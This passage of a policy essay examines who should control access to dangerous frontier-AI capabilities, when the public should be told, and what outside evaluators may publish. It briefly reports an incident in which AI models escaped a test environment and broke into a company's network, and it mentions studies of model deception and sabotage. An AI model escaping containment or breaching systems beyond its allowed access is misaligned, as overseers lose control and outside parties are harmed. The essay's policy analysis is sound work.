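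The secretary could then restrict the model for 45 days on a preliminary judgement, or for 90 days on a full written finding, with renewal of the 90-day restriction allowed only on fresh evidence. In each order, the secretary would have to give reasons and state what the developer must do to end it. The developer could get a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. Congress would receive every order.

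These rules would answer much of Conner's criticism. If they had applied in June, the government would have had to explain its action against Fable 5, and might have struggled to. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) doesn't count help with a cyber weapon as a catastrophic risk if that help is already publicly available, and Anthropic says several other models could find the same flaws. But a 45-day order could have lasted more than twice as long as the actual shutdown. The bill also makes these orders the only way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so an administration might try to use export controls and give a different reason.

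A verifier that depends on a developer for business also has a reason to be lenient. The bill tries to prevent this by requiring verifiers to report their funding sources and prove they are independent of the AI industry. Verifiers could also lose their licence if models they had approved turned out to be unsafe.

The FRONTIER Act sets no criteria for choosing early recipients, but it would probably affect them indirectly. It treats giving a model to outsiders for their own use as deployment, unless the main purpose is to develop or test the model. The developer running a programme like Glasswing would therefore seem to have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks by the day the first partners got access. The bill is still in committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

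PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) describes Senator Mark Warner's proposal to make developers give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes this as part of the first federal mandate for access before release. At the minimum rate, a year of fines would total $36.5 million, which the largest developers could easily afford. Having the weights would also let the NSA run the model itself, and the developer couldn't see how it was used or cut off access.

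A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require Energy Department testing before a powerful model could go on sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill would involve a department with expertise in nuclear weapons, but it is closer to the licensing that the White House says it rejects.

A House draft from June does the most for people who are usually left out. Cybersecurity Dive reports that AI companies would have to give US developers of critical open-source software access to models that can find and fix flaws, and CISA would pay for some of the repairs. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) adds that the government would also have to warn small and rural infrastructure operators about threats and tell them what help is available. But many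 important maintainers live outside the United States, and flaws in their code also put American hospitals at risk.

### How the arrangements compare

Speed matters most in the first few days, when a developer may need to secure the weights or call the maker of an affected system. Choosing the next 50 or 200 recipients usually allows a little more time, but commercial and political favouritism can do the most harm at this stage. The same body therefore doesn't have to make the decisions at both stages. A developer could take emergency steps by itself, then follow criteria that someone else had published, while a coordinator heard complaints and passed warnings to those outside the developer's network.

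The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above. "Reach" means how many kinds of danger each arrangement can cover and how many of the people who need a warning it can notify.

| Who decides | Speed | Secrecy | Conflict of interest | Accountability | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Good: can act the same day | Fair: tells few people at first, but contractors can leak | Poor: sells the model and competes with some applicants | Poor: no outside appeal | Fair: covers any danger, but mainly its own partners |
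| US government, as in 2026 | Fair: up to 30 days before partners get access | Fair: classified process, but officials have revealed findings | Poor: may want the model for spying or favour allies | Poor: unpublished rules | Fair: can alert every agency, but the order covers only cyber |
| Government under the FRONTIER Act | Fair: 72-hour warning, then a possible emergency order | Fair: more people see the evidence | Fair: outside verifiers, though developers hire them | Good: written reasons and court review | Fair: covers several dangers, but doesn't choose early recipients |
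| Coordinator inside government | Fair: one extra step, but ready-made groups | Fair: limited details, but one tempting target | Fair: sells nothing, but shares the government's interests | Fair: Congress can oversee it, but publication has no deadline | Good: covers every major danger and many defenders, mostly American |
| Coordinator outside government | Fair: can warn quickly, but can't give orders | Fair: few staff, but less access to classified protection | Good, if developers don't fund it | Fair, if it publishes its rules and hears appeals | Fair: could serve several countries, but only those that cooperate |

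## When should the public be told?

Hospital patients, bank customers and everyone else who depends on computers bear most of the risk from a dangerous AI capability, and they usually hear about it last. Anthropic's first partners, for example, had used Claude Mythos Preview for several weeks before the public learned what it could do.

### The case for telling everyone at once

People can only respond to a risk they know about. A hospital board that hears about a new hacking capability can pay for overdue software updates, and voters can press for stronger laws. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies complained to Senate leaders that people outside the AI companies, including lawmakers, know very little about what unreleased models can do.

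Their letter followed an incident, made public in July, in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests shortly before release could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. If the public hears about each model only on launch day, it will therefore learn of some dangers too late.

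Secrecy also hides favouritism and mistakes, such as the belief that no antitoxin worked against the new botulinum toxin. Outsiders can't correct such a mistake if they can't see the evidence for restricting a model, and they can't tell whether a developer chose its early recipients fairly.

Telling the public also involves more people, who may notice what the first testers missed. Governments and private testers spent thousands of hours examining Fable 5's safeguards before Amazon's researchers found a way past them.

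Finally, rivals will probably reach the same capability, and open-weight models have recently been only four to seven months behind the leading models. This is a better argument against keeping a finding secret for years than for publishing it immediately, because defenders can repair a great deal in four months.

### Does publicity speed up dangerous work?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a broader case for openness in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), when the evaluation team ARC Evals, now called METR, was deciding how much to publish. He wanted evaluators to share their test tasks, their results and what they had learned about models' strengths and weaknesses. He also wanted them to share some details of how to build AI agents (systems that use a language model to carry out tasks in steps) where those details were hard to separate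 from the results.

Christiano's main reason was that people handle risks badly when they underestimate AI. A developer that thinks its model is harmless will spend too little on security, and may wrongly assume that the model can't distinguish a test from the real world. Governments also tend to act on evidence of what models can do. Christiano guessed that a realistic improvement in public understanding could cut the risk from AI by "tens of percent".

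The opposing worry is that publishing good test results promotes the technology. Investors put in more money and researchers copy what worked, which leaves everyone less time to make the next models safe. Christiano accepted that this happens but guessed that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times the harm. The people advancing AI fastest already know what it can do, so publication mostly informs everyone else.

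Christiano also thought that faster progress now would partly slow progress later, because developers would already have made the easy improvements. For AI agents, Christiano guessed that speeding up progress by a day now would slow it by half a day later. If a day of preparation is worth twice as much once AI is very powerful as it is now, the two effects cancel out. If it is worth more than that, the faster start helps.

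These numbers are guesses, as Christiano said, and they come from someone who had helped to start the evaluation team. The post is also mostly about AI escaping human control, so it offers little guidance on criminals using a model against a hospital. Its case for publishing scores and general descriptions is much stronger than its case for publishing a working exploit. An announcement could also point a hostile state towards a particular weapon, and a general estimate of how publicity affects AI progress doesn't measure that risk.

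### What delay protects

Whether to publish depends on whether the news helps defenders more than it helps attackers. Suppose attacks would cause losses of *s* a week if nobody had repaired anything, and defenders repair a fraction *a* of the remaining systems each week. The losses shrink as repairs continue, and add up to *s*/*a*. Publication raises weekly losses to *p* and the repair rate to *b*, so the total becomes *p*/*b*. Publishing is better when

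*b*/*a* > *p*/*s*

Telling the public has to speed up repairs by a larger factor than it speeds up attacks. The table compares three choices using invented numbers. Its last column assumes attackers already have a comparable open-weight model, which raises weekly losses to 4 in the first two rows.

| What the developer publishes | Repairs a week | Losses a week at the start | Total losses | Total with a comparable open-weight model available |
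|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| The fact that the capability exists | 15% | 1.1 | 7 | 27 |
| The fact and the details of unfixed flaws | 20% | 5 | 25 | 25 |

The case for delay is strongest for harmful outputs such as zero-days and virus protocols, because an attacker can use them directly. Methods and transcripts come next, since a skilled attacker can adapt them. The case is weakest for the bare fact that a capability exists, which helps most attackers little but lets thousands of organisations start preparing.

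There are two exceptions. First, if nobody suspects that something is possible, rivals and spies may learn where to look from the news alone. An AI method for breaking widely used encryption could be such a case, although unconfirmed rumours of one spread in November without any announcement. Second, news can slow repairs. If an announcement prompts hundreds of people to send a volunteer the same bug reports, *b* could be lower than *a*.

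### Announcing the fact and holding the details

A middle course is to announce that the capability exists, withhold whatever would help an attacker, and set a date for publishing the rest. Google's Project Zero does something similar with software flaws. ARC Evals took the first two steps in August 2023, when it described some of its tests of GPT-4 and Claude but left out the transcripts and the design of the agents. Christiano thought the team should eventually share considerably more.

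The announcement has to be specific enough to act on. A hospital can do nothing with a statement that a model has "advanced cyber capabilities." If the developer instead says to expect urgent updates to imaging software over the next three months, the hospital can arrange staff to install them, and the warning doesn't reveal to attackers where the flaws are.

An embargo's start date also matters. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that officials encouraged companies to give the government models that were as close as possible to public release, rather than early versions. Suppose a developer confirms a dangerous capability on 1 March but gives the model to its first partners on 1 July. A 90-day embargo would end on 30 May if counted from the test result, and on 29 September if counted from the partners' access. Counting from the test result is safer because the developer's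 staff, and anyone who steals the model, could use the capability from March.

A short announcement is hard to check, though, and a developer may gain from making its model sound powerful. Someone outside the company needs to see the evidence and be free to contradict what the company says.

### What outside evaluators may publish

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit, employee-like access to the company, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

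On 12 September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators employee-level access to OpenAI. On 16 November, the company announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but agreed that the programme fell short. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* allows all four to publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

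| Evaluator | Access | What it may publish | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Its own reports, with no company veto | Narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, covering training, evaluations and internal use | Its findings, and the conditions and limits of its work | Redactions and requests for delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models | Its findings on released models, and any access OpenAI refused | Redactions, requests for delay, and nothing on internal-only models |
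| METR and Goodfire at OpenAI | An agreed scope for each | Their own findings | Redactions and requests for delay |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most here. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will see at least one such model. If they found that it had a dangerous capability, they couldn't tell the public. Their complete report would go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can announce that restrictions affected its conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing but not what it was.

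OpenAI's pilots also focus on alignment, safeguards and monitoring. For example, Transluce will study how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception. An evaluator hired for that work might never test whether a model can hack into a bank.

Past redactions seem to have been modest. Sato, who works at METR, listed what the team had removed from its 2025 report on GPT-5: some details of a checklist of OpenAI's assurances, some long extracts of the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. These removals didn't change METR's conclusions. But METR (2026) warned in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR therefore advised readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

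Anthropic has tried a better arrangement for redactions, in which someone outside the company reads the text that the public can't see. It let METR read the full version of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, and METR (2026) then publicly assessed the scope of the redactions and the reasons for them. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of another report.

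### Can an evaluator warn a government first?

Transluce's terms don't mention a right to warn a government. They let its staff take disputes over access or redactions to their contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee. An evaluator who had promised confidentiality would risk breaking the contract by going to a government without permission, unless a law protected the disclosure.

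Developers could fix this by adding a short exception to each contract that lets evaluators report an imminent and severe danger to a named agency, such as CAISI or AISI, at the same time as they tell the developer. The developer could then send the agency its own account, which would limit the damage from a mistaken warning. A general right to tell any official would be riskier, since each additional recipient could leak the finding.

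Reporting a dangerous capability to the US government no longer makes it likely that the public will learn of it. *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) reports that in June the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models and send the results through internal channels. The stated reason, national security, is a good one for withholding test methods and harmful outputs, but a poor one for withholding the existence of a capability that the developer has already announced.

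Illinois law will give the public another source of information. From 2028, it will require large developers to publish summaries of their independent audits, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). These audits check whether companies comply with the law, so the summaries may include little about a new capability.

### Protection for employees who speak up

California's SB 53 protects employees of AI developers whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for reporting a concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate it. The protection applies only if the employee reasonably believes that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers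 must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

These protections cover warnings to officials, so an employee who goes to a journalist can't rely on them. They also require a danger or a breach of the Act, and a dangerous capability may be neither. If a developer has locked a model away and told the affected software makers, an engineer who objects only to the secrecy probably has no protected complaint. The law's definition also excludes METR's staff when they work at Anthropic, because Anthropic doesn't employ them.

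Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies told senators in September that whistleblower protection deserved attention, but didn't include it in their minimum demands for a federal law.

### The calls to publish the White House framework

The public also has not seen the voluntary framework that the US government uses to review these models. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations asked President Trump on 9 September to release it. The signatories included the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen. They argued that the public needed to know the rules because the government would get the first look at very powerful technology and could restrict everyone else's access. They added that Congress needed the rules to write its own law.

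The coalition asked for the review's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some parts. The government would find it hard to withhold the structure on security grounds, because publishing it reveals no test questions. Publishing the standards is more difficult, because a precise standard could reveal the secret threshold.

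Five Democratic senators had proposed a similar division in August. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), they requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability, whether outside experts could take part in the benchmarking, and how a company could contest a decision. They warned that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models.

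Pressure continued through the autumn. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued under freedom of information law (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, two Democratic senators asked how the industry had influenced the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

The official reasons for secrecy are stronger for the tests than for the framework. Executive Order 14409 classifies the benchmarking process, and Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) suggests that some secrecy may be unavoidable. But the order neither classifies the framework nor requires anyone to publish it. A White House official told Axios that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That remark describes what the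 government may do but doesn't identify any harm from publication.

Even if the framework were published, the public might not hear about dangerous findings. *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (Axios, 2026) reports that the framework's final version has no process for reporting incidents to the public.

### What should end an embargo?

In the simple model above, if waiting is right in the first week, it is still right in the tenth, as long as attacks and repairs continue at the same rates. This suggests that an embargo should end when something changes, such as attackers getting the capability or defenders running out of useful work.

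After a leak, secrecy doesn't protect anyone from an attacker who already has the information, but how much the developer discloses should depend on what leaked. If a news site reports that a model exists, the developer can confirm it and keep the model's flaws private. If someone posts the model's weights, defenders need almost everything the developer knows. An early recipient that suspects a leak should have to tell the developer at once, because the developer may be the last to notice.

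**A comparable rival model.** An open-weight model with the same ability gives attackers what the embargo was meant to keep from them. In the last column of the table, this moves publishing everything from the worst choice to the best by a small margin. A closed rival matters less if its developer monitors users well. Developers may disagree about whether two models are comparable, and the one keeping the secret has an interest in denying that they are. AISI could run the same tests on both and announce when they became comparable.

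**A share of systems repaired.** This measures protection directly, but a developer can keep changing the total. Suppose it has reported 500 flaws and vendors have fixed 400, or 80%. If another scan finds 300 more, the share falls to 50%, although nobody is less safe. The developer therefore needs to close the list on a set day and start a new one for later discoveries. It should also count installed updates where it can, since a patch doesn't protect a hospital until the hospital installs it.

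A fixed publication date can easily be weeks too early or too late. But nobody has to prove anything for it to take effect, so a developer that dislikes the findings can't delay publication by disputing the evidence. People without early access also know how long they will have to wait.

A workable rule would set a deadline for full disclosure and end the embargo sooner if the findings leak or a comparable open-weight model appears. Suppose a developer confirms a capability on 1 March, announces it two weeks later and promises the test method and a full account by 29 June. If an open-weight model matches the capability on 20 May, the developer publishes the account then. If repairs are going well in June but need another month, an outside body could approve one extension and publish its reasons. Individual flaws would keep their own disclosure deadlines, so the general account wouldn't have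 to include them.

### When no fix exists

Some dangers can't be fixed the way a software flaw can, such as a model's ability to guide a novice through making a virus. In that case there is no reason to set a date for publishing the protocol, because publication would increase the danger without speeding up a defence. The developer should keep the protocol secret until a vaccine, a treatment or some other defence makes it much less useful, and somebody outside the company should review that decision regularly. A yearly review would match how the US government reconsiders the software flaws it keeps secret.

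The developer can usually tell the public that its model gives dangerous help with biology without naming the virus or the steps. Health agencies can then stockpile treatments and watch for unusual outbreaks, DNA sellers can check customers more carefully, and legislators can decide whether anyone should sell such a model. If even that statement would point to a particular method that few people know, the developer should first tell health and security agencies privately and agree with them on a vaguer public statement.

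Old equipment can have the same problem. A water company may run a controller whose manufacturer closed years ago, so no update will arrive. The company can still disconnect the controller from the internet, limit who can reach it, or replace it. The developer should publish that advice as soon as it is ready and withhold the exploit while many of the controllers remain in use.
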